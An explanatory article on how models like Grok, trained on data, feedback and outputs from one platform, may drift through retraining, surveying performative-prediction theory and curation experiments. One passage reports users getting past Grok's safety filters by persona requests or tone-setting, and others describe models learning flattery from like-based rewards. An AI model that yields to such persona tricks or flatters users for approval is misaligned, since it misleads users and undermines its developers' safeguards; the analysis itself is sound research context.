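# Models whose training data, feedback and outputs share one platform

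## What does it mean for a model's data, feedback and outputs to share one platform?

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use them in private chats, but a few models now also post on social networks. The best known of these is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It replies in public when users of X (formerly Twitter) tag its account. X reserves the right to give xAI public posts, counts of the reactions to them, and conversations with Grok, and xAI can train later versions of Grok on all of this data.

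In a *closed loop*, a model posts on a platform, users react, and the developer trains the next version on the platform's posts and those reactions. The worry is that this could change a model's preferences, or what it will output, without anyone deciding to change them. No published study has followed a deployed language model through a full cycle, so the evidence comes from theory and from systems that contain part of the loop.

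### One post, once round the loop

Suppose a city is about to vote on rent control, and a user posts that the policy will wreck the housing market. Another user tags the platform's model and asks whether that is true.

What sharing a platform means for a model depends mostly on how the developer trained it. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter stage on narrower material, such as example conversations. Many developers also use *reward from human preferences*, in which people rate answers or choose between them, and training makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. Once the model is running, the *system prompt* gives it standing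 instructions, which the developer places ahead of every conversation, and *live search* fetches current posts or web pages for it to use in its answers.

The model produces a *probability distribution*, which is a list of possible answers with probabilities that add up to one. Suppose that on this question it has a 50% chance of leading with the drawbacks of rent control and a 50% chance of leading with the protection rent control gives tenants. This time it leads with the drawbacks and states them bluntly.

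Opponents of the measure like the reply and repost it. Supporters attack it, some at length. The platform's *recommender system*, a model that decides which posts each user sees, usually works by predicting *engagement*, meaning clicks, likes, replies, reposts and viewing time. Attacks count as engagement too, so the recommender shows the reply to many more people. By evening there are hundreds of posts about it, including screenshots, jokes, and a columnist's remark that even the bot admits it.

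A few months later the developer gathers text for the next version, including the thread and the posts about it, each with its count of likes. Pretraining on them makes the blunt answer a slightly more probable continuation of a question about rent control. If the developer also rewards the model for the sort of reply that drew likes, the blunt answer becomes more probable still. Suppose the new version leads with the drawbacks 60% of the time. When somebody tags it under another post about housing, the next round starts from that rate.

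When a model's data, feedback and outputs share one platform, the resulting loop can reinforce the model's behavior or counteract it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on *performative prediction*, the theory of models whose deployment changes the data on which developers later train and judge them. In a self-fulfilling loop, a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which helps cause the default. In a self-negating loop, a hospital's model predicts that a patient will return within weeks, so the hospital arranges follow-up care and the patient stays well. On a shared platform, a blunt reply that wins likes resembles the bank's prediction, while one that provokes many rebuttals could leave the model's next version with more training text against that answer than for it.

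Users can also influence a model deliberately. Fybish and Susnjak describe adversarial loops, in which people who know how a model responds change their behaviour to get the result they want. In the rent-control case, organised tenants or landlords might flood the thread. Fybish and Susnjak also describe a less visible effect, the sampling loop, in which groups that shrink from one round to the next supply less and less of the data, and in extreme cases vanish from it. Tenants who quit the platform over the reply would have no influence on the next version.

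### Systems that have part of the loop

Three *channels* connect the model to the platform. Training data is the text the model learns to continue, feedback is the set of user reactions the developer trains on, and outputs are what the model shows or writes to users. In many older and better-studied systems, two of these channels run through the same group of people or the same body of text.

| System | Training data | Feedback | Outputs | What evidence from it covers |
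|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender system | No | Yes | Yes | How a model and its audience change each other when the model picks what people see |
| Private chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings | No | Yes | Yes | What users' approval teaches a language model, flattery included |
| Model pretrained on a web that contains its own text | Yes | No | Yes | What happens to a model's range and opinions when its own writing, or writing about it, comes back as data |
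| Model living on a social platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | The whole cycle in principle; in practice, public posts and company statements |

The data a recommender learns from is a log of reactions, so it counts as feedback. People write the posts, and the recommender only ranks them. Years of evidence on recommenders can therefore help us judge whether a model and its users drift together, but it is little help in judging whether a model picks up opinions from text.

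Users judge what the chatbot writes, but no wider audience sees it or posts rebuttals for the next version to learn from. This case is less distinct when a developer trains on whole conversations, since the model's own words then return as data. The web-trained model's text also returns as training data, but without a score.

The effects of the channels can compound on a social platform, so the evidence on each one can't simply be added up. A single like may count towards a reward, and it also prompts the recommender to spread the reply. More people then quote it and argue over it, which puts more of it into the training data. An experiment with only one channel open would miss this compounding, and nobody has measured how large it is. Ordinary data cleaning should reduce it somewhat. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, says that it removes duplicates from its training data, which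 would take out exact copies of the reply but leave paraphrases and arguments about it.

Outsiders can at least see the public posts and the reactions to them. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025, along with their likes, reposts and replies. The large collections of private chats that researchers had previously relied on contain no such public reactions. Grok's replies drew about 39 likes on average, excluding the post that opened each thread. A developer could use these reactions as a training signal, but the dataset cannot show whether xAI did.

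### What counts as value drift

*Value drift* is an unintended change, from one version of a model to the next, in what it favours, asserts or will do on a fixed set of test questions. The questions must be fixed because users' questions change with the news, and different questions will produce different answers even if the model hasn't changed. For the same reason, the tester keeps the system prompt constant and turns off live search.

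One answer per question is not enough to detect a small drift, because the model draws each answer from a distribution. In the rent control example, where the figure moved from 50% to 60%, asking each version 100 times would typically produce a gap of about seven percentage points by chance alone, so a ten-point gap is weak evidence of a real change. With 1,000 tries per version, the typical chance gap shrinks to about two points, and the same ten-point shift stands out clearly.

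It is harder to judge whether a change is unintended, because developers often change their models on purpose. X's listed aims for training on user data include developing Grok's sense of humour, making its responses more engaging, and keeping it "politically unbiased". If one training run made Grok both funnier and contemptuous of one political party, only the contempt would count as drift.

Some changes to a model are hard to classify as chosen or unchosen. If a developer uses likes as a reward and the model learns to flatter users, the developer chose the reward but presumably not the flattery. The sensible rule is therefore to call a change chosen only if the developer named it beforehand, in a specification, a release note or the system prompt. Outsiders can't distinguish a change the developer wanted but didn't disclose from one that nobody wanted.

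Drift can also have causes outside the loop. Fybish and Susnjak call a shift in the data *endogenous* when the deployed model caused it and *exogenous* when something else did. If rents collapse and half the city's residents change their minds, the next version's answer may change too, even if the previous version had no influence. The clean way to separate the two kinds of shift would be to train two models the same way, but remove from one model's data the earlier version's posts, the reactions to them, and whatever people wrote about them. Deliberate changes and outside events would affect both models equally, so the loop would account for any remaining difference on the test questions beyond the usual variation between training runs. Only the developer can run that comparison. It would be expensive, and finding every post that the earlier version had influenced would be close to impossible.

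### Three speeds

Retraining, which means fitting a new version to data gathered while the previous one was in use, is the slowest way for a platform to affect a model. The fastest way is through a single thread, where the posts above the model's reply are part of its input, so a sneering thread can get a sneering reply within seconds. Migliarini and colleagues found that users got past Grok's safety filters without elaborate technical attacks, by asking it to adopt a persona or by setting a tone for it to mirror. Threads in their collection most often had three turns, though a few had as many as 4,000. Earlier posts influence the reply without changing the model's weights, and a new thread starts without them.

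Live search works over minutes to days. According to X, Grok can search public posts on X and the wider web when answering a question. On the evening of the rent-control quarrel, a user in an unrelated thread might ask about housing, and the search might return posts about the model's earlier reply. This is a small feedback loop that involves no training. Unlike a single thread, it can reach anyone who asks, and it lasts as long as the posts remain easy to find. The developer can stop it in an afternoon by excluding those posts from the search.

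Retraining changes the weights, so it affects the model everywhere, including in conversations outside the platform. The delay between collecting data and releasing a model can be short. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) says that the latest data was collected in June 2026 and that the model reached the EU market on 14 July. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. The revised edition for that release, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), describes it as Grok 4.5 with additional fine-tuning and says that the company keeps refining the model on new data. A post could in principle help shape a new version within weeks. It is unclear whether any post on X did so between July and August, since the only added material the company names for Grok 4.6 is anonymised data from Cursor, a coding tool.

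Value drift, as defined above, can only come from retraining. The faster routes can still contribute to it, because a sneer that the model copies from a thread becomes a public post, which the developer may later collect for training. They also make drift harder to diagnose. When a model's behaviour changes overnight, the cause is more likely to be an edited system prompt, a search result or a hostile thread than retraining, so even a striking screenshot is weak evidence that the weights changed.

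### What X and Meta say they train on

X's help pages list what it may share with xAI for training and fine-tuning: public posts, their metadata "such as engagement and reposts", public audio conversations, public profiles, and users' inputs to Grok and the results. X's terms of service, as recorded by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, license the company to use users' content to train AI models, "whether generative or another type". Users can opt out in their settings or make their accounts private. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reported in June that American accounts are included by default.

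X discloses two exceptions to the opt-out. Pressing thumbs up or thumbs down on a conversation makes it available for training regardless of the user's setting. Grok also learns from people's use of any X feature it powers, such as recommendations, whatever they have chosen. So something called Grok helps make recommendations as well as write replies. X does not explain what "learn" means here, or whether the system that ranks posts shares any weights with the one that writes replies.

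X's wording mostly covers what the company may do, while the training summaries from Grok's developer are more definite about what it did. (The developer renamed itself SpaceXAI during the summer. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) use the name SpaceXSI, and X's help pages still call it xAI.) In August SpaceXAI named X posts as part of Grok 4.5's pretraining text, where in July xAI had listed only "social media posts". It also confirmed that it trained on user interactions and on synthetic data from its own models, including Grok 4.3. An earlier Grok's writing therefore reaches a later Grok within the company, whether or not any of it is posted on X.

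The record does not show whether or how engagement on X is used as feedback to train Grok. X allows itself to share engagement data for training. According to ConductAtlas' *Public X posts and engagement data used* (2026), the July 2026 version of xAI's privacy policy, since replaced, said the service used views, likes, reposts and replies. But the clause gave no purpose, and it could refer to ranking search results as easily as to training. The August training summary does not mention engagement. A like on one of Grok's replies might serve as a reward, help decide which posts enter the training data, or have no effect on training.

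X and its sister company also don't disclose whether anyone removes Grok's own replies before training, or what share of the more than 10 trillion tokens of text comes from X. These omissions matter as much for the loop. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a zero in December 2025 for disclosing its largest sources of usage data, and the 2026 summaries still don't break down those sources. The policies also keep changing. In November 2026, after a request from the Irish regulator, X suspended training on information about other people that its agent Grok Bot had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

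Meta similarly says that it trains its AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram and on people's interactions with its AI features, along with licensed, public and synthetic data, and that it adds new material on a rolling basis. In the EU, Meta planned to use only adults' posts and comments and to let people object (*Making AI Work Harder for Europeans*, 2025). PolitiFact found that Meta does not train on private messages from Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger. Meta says most of the data is unlabeled but some labels may record "human ratings", and it does not specify whether the raters are its users or people it hired. Its transparency page also does not mention likes, the proportions of each type of data, or what happens to text that its own AI wrote and people then posted.

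## Does repeated retraining settle down, and on what?

In the rent-control example, one round of retraining raised the model's rate of leading with the drawbacks from 50% to 60%. The next round might raise it to 70%, leave it at 60%, or lower it towards 50%. The outcome depends on how strongly the model's behaviour shapes its next training data.

Social scientists studied this problem long before machine learning, because public forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would act on them. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In 1954 Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, argued against Morgenstern that a public forecast could still be accurate. Hardt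 and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate the argument in their survey *Performative Prediction* with a square that has the published forecast along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the outcome it causes up the side. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge to the right and must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. The forecast at that point comes true even though everyone has read it.

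The drawing proves that such a forecast exists but doesn't show how to find one. Developers whose models go out of date usually retrain them on newer data. Much of the theory of performative prediction is about what happens when they do this repeatedly.

### Stable models and optimal models

In ordinary machine learning, the developer assumes that the data come from one fixed source and looks for the model with the lowest average *loss* on them. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for example by its squared error. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed source with a *distribution map*, which gives, for each possible model, the data that would result from deploying it. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

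A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it has produced would give the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

The stable model and the model with the lowest loss can differ even in a very small case. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model forecasts 50%, and each extra point on the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. A forecast of 75% is stable because it raises the true chance to exactly 75%. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, even though it raises the true chance only to about 77%. Its error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable forecast, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

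A model can reach a low loss by fitting people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to fit, which they call *steering*. So "optimal" is a technical term here and doesn't imply approval.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining leads to a stable model. Let s be the *sensitivity* of the data, meaning the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters move by one unit. Let c be the *curvature* of the loss, which measures how steeply it rises as the parameters leave their best values. Finally, let m be the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Moving the model by one unit then shifts the data by at most s, which in turn moves the best-fitting model by at most s·m/c. Retraining converges to a single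 stable model if

s·m/c < 1, or equivalently s < c/m.

Each round leaves at most that fraction of the remaining distance. If the ratio is 0.5, ten rounds leave less than 0.1% of it. If the ratio is 0.95, they may leave as much as 60%.

The theorem comes with a bound of 2·L·s/c on the distance between a stable model and an optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If people barely react to the model, s is small and the stable model is close to an optimal one.

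Self-defeating predictions can converge too. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a travel app. When the app predicts a quick trip, more people take the route, which slows the trip. Suppose the route takes 30 minutes in dry weather. In rain it would take 42 if the app still predicted 30, but each minute added to the prediction deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by half a minute. If the app predicts 42 minutes, the trip takes 36. Retrained on that, the app predicts 36, and the trip takes 39. The next predictions are 39, 37.5 and 38.25, which alternate above and below 38 and get closer to it each time. A prediction of 38 is exactly right, so in this case the stable model is also optimal.

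The theorem's conditions are strict. Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which retraining never converges once s reaches c/m. If the loss has no curvature at all, a model can jump between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how weakly people react to it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the same threshold for retraining in small steps by gradient descent, the method behind most modern training. In their simulations below the threshold, releasing a new model after every update generally worked better when the model's influence was weak, and waiting to gather more data between releases worked better when its influence was strong.

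Many real decisions break the theorem's assumptions because people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes public schools in Wisconsin that offer extra help to students whose predicted score falls below a cutoff, and the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. In an exaggerated version, a student with a predicted chance of 50% or less gets help and always graduates, while a student with a higher prediction gets none and always drops out. No single prediction is right, and a developer who retrains on the latest data will predict 1, then 0, then 1 again, without end.

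A stable model can also exist but be impractical to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once s·m/c is clearly above 1, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which nobody expects a fast method.

The reassuring case requires weak influence, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call that requirement "patently false in practice". The original paper offers little evidence against them, because its experiment used real credit records but simulated the loan applicants' reactions to the model with a formula that the researchers chose. Weak influence is an especially odd assumption for a social platform, where the recommender is designed to change what people look at.

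### When the model causes most of the outcome

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) examines what happens when the model's influence is large. The result is more encouraging than the earlier theorem suggests, and it takes only a few lines to derive.

Take a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. Let f be the model's predictions, one per video. Let f∗ be the *stable signal*, the part of the watch time that does not depend on the model. Hardt suggests that it might stand for the quality of the video. The platform gives more prominent places to videos with high predictions, so a high prediction itself produces more watching. Suppose that on average

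watch time = a·f∗ + b·f,

where a is the weight of the stable signal and b is the *feedback strength*. The developer fits the next model by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large predictions, δ·f². Setting δ to zero removes the penalty.

The deployed model also changes how often each video turns up in the data. This doesn't affect the result, because the best prediction for a video depends only on the average watch time for that video. Call that average y. The developer wants the f that minimises (f − y)² + δ·f², and setting the derivative to zero gives f = y/(1 + δ). Replacing y with the formula for watch time gives the retraining rule:

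f(t+1) = (a·f∗ + b·f(t)) / (1 + δ).

The predictions stop changing at f = a·f∗/(1 + δ − b). Subtracting this fixed point from both sides of the rule shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges whenever the absolute value of b is less than 1 + δ.

Now let a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and δ = 0, so that the model's own predictions have nine times the weight of the stable signal. The fixed point is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) times f∗, which is f∗. If the first model overrated long videos, that bias shrinks to 35% of its original size after 10 rounds and to 10% after 22. The model converges to f∗ despite the signal's small weight because the same signal is added every round, while nothing renews the initial bias.

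How long 22 rounds take depends on the release schedule. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might deploy a new model a few dozen times a year, in which case the bias would mostly disappear within a year. With one new model a month, that would take almost two years.

With b = 1.2 and no penalty, the bias grows by 20% each round and is about six times its original size after ten rounds. A penalty of δ = 0.5 restores convergence because it reduces the growth factor to 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, which is below 1. After ten rounds, about 11% of the original distance to the limit remains. The predictions settle at a third of f∗, so they are too small but still rank the videos correctly.

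Without a penalty, when b = 1.2, the fixed point is 0.1/(1 − 1.2), or −0.5 times f∗, so the model rates the best videos lowest. The platform then shows those videos less, few people watch them, and the resulting data match the model's predictions exactly. This makes the model performatively stable even though its ranking is backwards. Ordinary retraining moves away from this point, so a developer is unlikely to reach it by accident, but a method designed to find the stable model would go straight to it.

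Developers could in principle measure b from three successive versions of a model. The change from the second version to the third is b/(1 + δ) times the change from the first to the second, so they can divide the later change by the earlier one and solve for b. Suppose the true signal for a video is 1 and the three versions predict 2, 1.9 and 1.81. The changes are −0.1 and −0.09, which gives b = 0.9. The stable part is then 1.9 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.1, as it should be.

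However, Hardt points out that this estimate fails if the surroundings change between rounds. If an outside event raises the stable part from 0.1 to 0.15 before the third version, that version predicts 1.86, and the same calculation gives b = 0.4. On a platform where the news changes daily, a developer could easily underestimate the model's influence by more than half.

### Why only the direction survives

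Besides a penalty, Hardt analyses another way to control strong feedback, which is to rescale the predictions after each round so that their overall size is always 1. This is harmless if the platform only uses the predictions to rank videos, since multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the order.

The full list of predictions can be pictured as an arrow with one coordinate for each video. Rescaling fixes the arrow's length, so only its direction can change. Each round stretches the current arrow to length b, adds a step of length a along f∗, and shrinks the result back to length 1, which turns the arrow slightly towards f∗. Hardt proved that each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between them by at most b/(a + b). This is below 1 for any positive a, so the arrow's direction converges to that of f∗ however strong the feedback is, unless the first model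 points exactly the opposite way. Stronger feedback slows the convergence. With a = 0.1, the tangent takes at most 29 rounds to fall to a tenth of its starting value when b = 1.2, and at most about 230 when b = 10.

Either method preserves only the ranking of the predictions. Their final size doesn't indicate the size of the signal, because it depends either on the penalty and the feedback strength or on the developer's rescaling.

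That may be enough for a recommender, but it is a serious limitation for a language model, because the size of a preference affects what the model says. Hardt shows that the same retraining rule applies to yes-or-no outcomes, with log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) in place of predictions. In the rent control example, if people left to themselves would lead with the drawbacks 55% of the time, the log-odds is 0.2. With a feedback strength of 0.9, the stable model has a log-odds of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so it leads with the drawbacks 88% of the time. A model that starts at 50% reaches about 79% after ten rounds.

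Retraining has converged in the correct direction, since people do lean slightly towards the drawbacks, but it has turned that slight lean into near-certainty. This would meet the definition of value drift, provided the developer hadn't asked for it. The problem was absent from the video example only because a and b added up to 1.

### Language models that train on their own text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models whose training data include text from earlier versions. Suppose each new training set contains a fixed share of fresh human text, and the rest is a random sample of the current model's output. With unlimited data and perfect training, the next model's probabilities equal those in the mixture. The model's distance from the human text therefore shrinks each round to its previous value multiplied by the model-written share.

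Suppose human text leads with the drawbacks of rent control 50% of the time and the current model does so 60% of the time. If a tenth of each version's training data is fresh, the rate falls to 59% in the next version, about 58% in the one after, and 51% in the 22nd. The gap from the human rate shrinks by a tenth with each version, as in the video example with b = 0.9.

If the developer instead keeps all the earlier text and adds to it each round, each round's fresh text makes up an ever smaller part of the whole. Hardt proved that the error then falls only as a power of the number of rounds, with the fresh share of each addition as the exponent. With 10% fresh text, the error after t rounds is roughly t to the power −0.1. After 1,000 rounds it has only about halved, which leaves the model at around 55%. Cutting the error to a tenth would take about ten billion rounds, compared with about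 a hundred if half of each addition is fresh.

The fresh share can shrink over time without ruining convergence, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. If the share starts at a half and halves every round, the sum stays finite, and about 29% of the original error remains permanently. With no fresh text at all, the model in this idealised setting doesn't change, so any initial bias is permanent.

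Retraining on a real platform is likely to distort a model more than these results suggest. They assume unlimited data, but real training sets are finite and can miss rare phrases and views, a problem studied in the experiments on model collapse. They also assume that the model's text enters the data unfiltered, but users repost some replies and ignore others. This selection can shift the model toward the kinds of replies users repost, whereas a random sample of its output can only slow its return to human text.

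The fresh text also has to be independent of the model. A filter for machine-written posts would let through a post that a person wrote after arguing with the model, even though the model helped cause it. The share of X's public posts that are independent of Grok in this sense may be very high, since most conversations there never involve it, but nobody has published an estimate.

### Stability however people react

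The theorems so far restrict how people respond to the model. Hardt assumes that responses follow a particular formula, and Perdomo and colleagues assume that they are weak and smooth. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms*, Farina and Perdomo removed such restrictions but had to accept a looser kind of stability.

Farina and Perdomo's result concerns algorithms that update a model round by round. The *regret* of such an algorithm is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that, in hindsight, would have done best on the same data. Many standard methods, including common forms of gradient descent, have *no regret*, which means that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose a developer keeps every version that such a method produces and serves each user one of them at random. They proved that this mixture is stable to within the average regret. No single model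 would have done noticeably better on the data that the mixture produces, so the developer has no reason to switch.

The proof needs no assumption about people because regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model and then picks the most damaging data. Users who react to a model can't do more damage than that. The guarantee also extends to data that depend on the whole history of versions, which suits a platform where old posts stay online. In that case, it applies to the sequence of models, not to a random mixture of them.

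In the toy school, a developer who retrained on only the latest data swung between predicting 1 and 0. One who retrains on all the data so far, starting from a prediction of 0, will predict 1, then 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, and so on towards 1/2. Keeping old data damps the swings, but in Hardt's language-model case it also preserved old errors, so a developer who never discards data takes far longer to correct mistakes.

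It isn't clear how much of this carries over to large language models. Companies do not normally serve a random choice from all the versions they have released. The number of versions needed is also a problem. For the general case of gradient descent, the guaranteed error falls with the square root of the number of deployments, so halving it takes four times as many. Farina and Perdomo later found a much faster method, which needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters in the model. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. That number may be manageable for a credit score with 20 parameters, but a language model has billions, and its developer releases perhaps a dozen versions a year.

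### A stable model can be the worst one available

If retraining converges, the developer has a model that fits the data it produces. This fit doesn't guarantee that the model is good. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that such a model can be the worst of all.

In their example the model is a single number, and s·m/c can be anything between a half and one, which is within the range where retraining is sure to converge. If s·m/c is 0.75, each round multiplies the model by 0.75, so it shrinks towards zero, the only stable point. With the curvature set to 1, the model's loss on its own data is −0.25 times the square of the number. If the number starts at 1, the loss rises from −0.25 to 0, which is the highest loss any model can have here. Each new version does better than the last on the old data but worse on the data it goes on to create.

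This is consistent with the earlier bound on the gap between stable and optimal models, because in this example the bound is so wide that it covers every possible model. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and never learn how those ideas would fare outside.

Checking a model against outcomes does not solve the problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that developers can always find predictions that match what happens, even within many subgroups, however people react to them. The same paper proves that such predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a forecaster might give every student a 50% chance of graduating, which leads teachers to treat all students alike, so that half of each group graduates. The forecast would match the outcomes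 in every group, even if a different forecast would have made it much easier to tell who would graduate. Anyone looking at the data would conclude that the forecaster was good and had no influence on the outcomes.

Testing a model on recent posts can therefore miss value drift. If the model and the platform's users have both come to lead with the drawbacks of rent control 88% of the time, the test won't detect the drift. The fixed test questions would still reveal the change, as would comparison with people who don't use the platform.

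### What the stable signal would be on a social platform

Hardt concludes that if display ranking accounts for 90% of a click and item quality for 10%, repeated optimisation will eventually settle on item quality. This follows mathematically from the assumptions, but as a prediction about social media it depends heavily on what "quality" means.

The stable signal is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. When the outcome is a click or a like, the signal is whatever makes people click or like regardless of what the platform promotes. Some of that is surely quality, but some of it may be that people stop to look at an insult or enjoy hearing that they are right. Retraining does not separate these. If Grok's developer rewarded it for likes, and cruel jokes reliably drew more likes than careful answers, retraining would replace the accidental quirks of early versions with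 a steady preference for cruel jokes, and under the theory this outcome would still be a success.

The conclusion also assumes that the feedback strength, b, is about the same for every item. Hardt shows that when b varies, the final ranking need not follow the signal. Suppose a calm reply has a stable part of 0.10 and a b of 0.5, while an insulting reply has a stable part of 0.06 but a b of 0.9, because people join in once the platform promotes it. The calm reply settles at 0.10/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 and the insulting one at 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6. The model ends up rating the insulting reply three times as high, even though people like the calm one better. Letting b vary seems more realistic for a social platform than using a single value, although nobody has published measurements of b for different kinds of post.

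The remaining assumption is that the model cannot change the signal, though the signal may change for other reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats each round's data as a blend of the response to the model and an outside shift. Hardt shows that changes of this kind do limited harm. As long as the feedback stays below the threshold, two models with different starting points end up making the same predictions, and both follow the signal as it changes.

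If the model itself changes what people want, the stable result of retraining would partly reflect the model's own past influence. Suppose users slightly prefer blunt replies to gentle ones, and two years of blunt replies strengthen that preference. A developer who watched the model converge could not tell whether it had learned its users' taste or created it.

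## What happens when users' preferences move with the model?

The convergence results so far assumed that a model cannot change what people want. A *preference shift* occurs when what the model shows or tells users changes what they want. If preferences can shift, retraining may still converge, but the result can depend on the model's starting point.

Suppose a model leads with the drawbacks of rent control 80% of the time, while its users would do so 50% of the time. In each round of retraining, the model keeps 90% of its own position and takes 10% from the users. If the users never change their minds, the model's 30-point bias shrinks towards zero.

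If the users move too, keeping 95% of their own position each round and taking 5% from the model, the two positions converge faster than before, but they meet at 60%. The users move half as fast as the model, so they cover 10 points of the distance while the model covers 20. A third of the model's original bias remains permanently, and the users now share it. If they took only 1% from the model each round, the two would meet at about 53%.

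Nothing else influences the users in this example. If they also moved 1% of the way back to their original view each round, the shared bias would eventually disappear. Halving it would take just over 100 rounds, or almost nine years with one new model a month.

### What users choose, the next model learns

Users can influence what a developer keeps for training by choosing some outputs over others, which is called *curation*. The image generator Midjourney makes several versions of each picture, and users enlarge the one they prefer. The public dataset JourneyDB collected only the enlarged versions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when developers repeatedly retrain on such data.

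In the model, the generator produces K candidates and a user picks one by the *Luce rule*, which makes the chance of picking a candidate proportional to e^r. Here r is the candidate's reward, a number for how much users like it. If users choose between a blunt reply with a reward of 1 and a gentle one with a reward of 0, they pick the blunt one 73% of the time. The developer then retrains the generator on the chosen items, and the cycle repeats.

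If users' tastes stay fixed, the average of e^r rises every round until all the outputs have the same reward. The generator then produces only the kinds of output that users like most, out of those its first version could make. When K is very large, t rounds have the same effect as training on reward from human preferences with a penalty proportional to 1/t for moving away from the original model. A developer who uses likes only to select posts for the training data, and never as a reward, could get much the same result.

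Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and a formula standing in for users kept 2,500. When the formula favoured airplanes, the generator's output narrowed to airplanes over ten rounds.

Another of their runs, which is closer to value drift, used a formula that favoured any image a classifier could label with high confidence, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. In the same way, users who merely like confident replies could push a model against rent control if it happens to sound more confident when it lists the drawbacks.

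*Reference data* comes from a source that the model has not influenced. When reference data made up two-thirds of each round's training set, the classes stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the generator stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if curated data makes up less than 1/K of the total, where K is the number of candidates users choose among. With four candidates, the limit is a quarter. But Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when hostile users did some of the choosing.

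### When tastes follow the model

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' preferences also change, moving a small step towards the model's average output after each retraining. An item's reward is now a number between −1 and 1 that measures how well its features match users' current preferences. A setting called *sharpness* controls how strictly users' choices follow the reward. If one item's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, users choose it 55% of the time at a sharpness of 1 and 73% of the time at a sharpness of 5.

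If the developer trains only on chosen outputs, any item with a large enough head start eventually becomes the only one the model produces and the only one users want. But the proof requires a very large head start. For items with no features in common, the winner must already make up more than seven-eighths of the model's output, and users must already strongly prefer it.

With enough reference data, there is only one equilibrium, and the model and its users reach it from any starting point, so the initial bias has no lasting effect, as with a fixed signal. But the theorem's threshold is extremely conservative. At a sharpness of 1, it guarantees convergence only if the model's own output makes up less than about 0.3% of the training data. At a sharpness of 5, which Wei and colleagues used in their main experiments, the limit falls to about one part in ten billion. The limit does not depend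 on how fast preferences move.

The experiments were stable at far higher shares of reference data. Wei and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, with calculated preferences instead of human ones. When the initial preference was for airplanes and the generator trained only on chosen outputs, airplanes rose from about 10% of its images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the initial preference was for cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to even in both cases.

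With half reference data, the mix stabilized but was still lopsided, with the airplane share settling at about 50%, five times its share in the reference data. Wei and colleagues therefore treat the choice of reference data as a design problem.

These runs are better evidence about fixed preferences than about moving ones. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so in 20 rounds they could cover at most about 18% of the distance. In a separate run at 30% per round, airplanes took over more slowly. The generator had started with a balanced mix, which initially weakened the preference for airplanes. The CIFAR-10 runs did not cover the reverse case, a biased model whose users start out neutral, which matters most for value drift.

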